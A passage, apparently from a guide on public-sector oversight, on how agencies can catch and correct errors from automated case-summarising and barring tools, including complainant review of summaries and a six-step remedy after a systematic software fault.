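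An agency can offer its own remedy. Since 2013, prosecutors in England and Wales have let victims ask for a review of many decisions not to prosecute. A regulator could do the same for complaints about possible serious harm, and require a second official to read the file without the summary. The Home could then challenge a closure on Mr Field's behalf. Offering reviews for every complaint about a late parcel would take too much time.

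A cheaper protection is to send each complainant the summary of her complaint before closing the case. The woman who reported the mortgage broker would notice that the summary described a quarrel over fees and left out the false income. She already knows what she wrote, so showing her the summary reveals nothing about other witnesses. The agency should ask complainants how they want to receive their summaries, because a letter about abuse may be dangerous if the abuser opens it. If a complainant does not reply, the official should not treat her silence as agreement.

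### After a systematic fault

Suppose a DBS reviewer finds that version 12 of the barring tool skipped handwritten letters like the one about Mr Price. That version handled 3,600 cases in the three months DBS used it. An individual appeal would correct at most one case, so DBS has to look for any other affected cases itself.

1. **Stop using the faulty version.** The owner suspends it for every file that might contain handwriting, or for all files if the software cannot identify these reliably. Staff preserve the existing summaries and logs before a developer changes anything.

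2. **Identify the affected cases.** The version number identifies 3,600 cases. If the processing log shows unread handwriting in 360 of them, staff can start with those. They should also check a random sample of the others, in case the log has missed some pages.

3. **Reread the original files.** At 72 minutes each, 360 files take 432 hours, or 27 hours for each of 16 caseworkers. Without the log, rereading all 3,600 would take ten times as long. Staff should start with closed cases in which someone may still be in danger, then check bans that are in force. The reader should not be the official who made the decision, and should not see the old summary or the result until she has reached her own view.

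4. **Notify people.** DBS should tell everyone whose decision the missing evidence could have changed, explain what it overlooked as far as other people's safety allows, and describe how to respond. If an appeal deadline is near, DBS should tell people at once and support a request for more time. It should also contact the people who referred closed cases, because they may have new information. Writing to everyone in the 3,600 cases before the rereading would be more open, but it could alarm thousands of people whom the fault did not affect and warn someone under a renewed investigation.

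5. **Reopen decisions.** The agency needs a legal power to do this. DBS can review a person's place on a barred list at any time and remove them because of its own error if it no longer considers the bar appropriate. Other agencies may need a tribunal or court to set a final decision aside, and may be too late to impose a penalty in a wrongly closed case. If new evidence makes a case stronger, the person has to receive it and have a chance to answer before the agency acts against them. Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much a review of this kind can change. It re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that its computer system had made without human involvement and found about 93% of them wrong. That system did not summarise evidence, but most of its errors would have stood if the agency had waited for individual appeals.

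6. **Publish the result.** The agency should report when the fault began, how many cases it affected, how many files staff reread and how many decisions changed, counting wrongful bans and wrongful closures separately. It should update its register entry and describe the test that a replacement version has to pass. If DBS found 12 wrongful closures among the 360 files but published only the number of successful appeals, the public figure could be zero.
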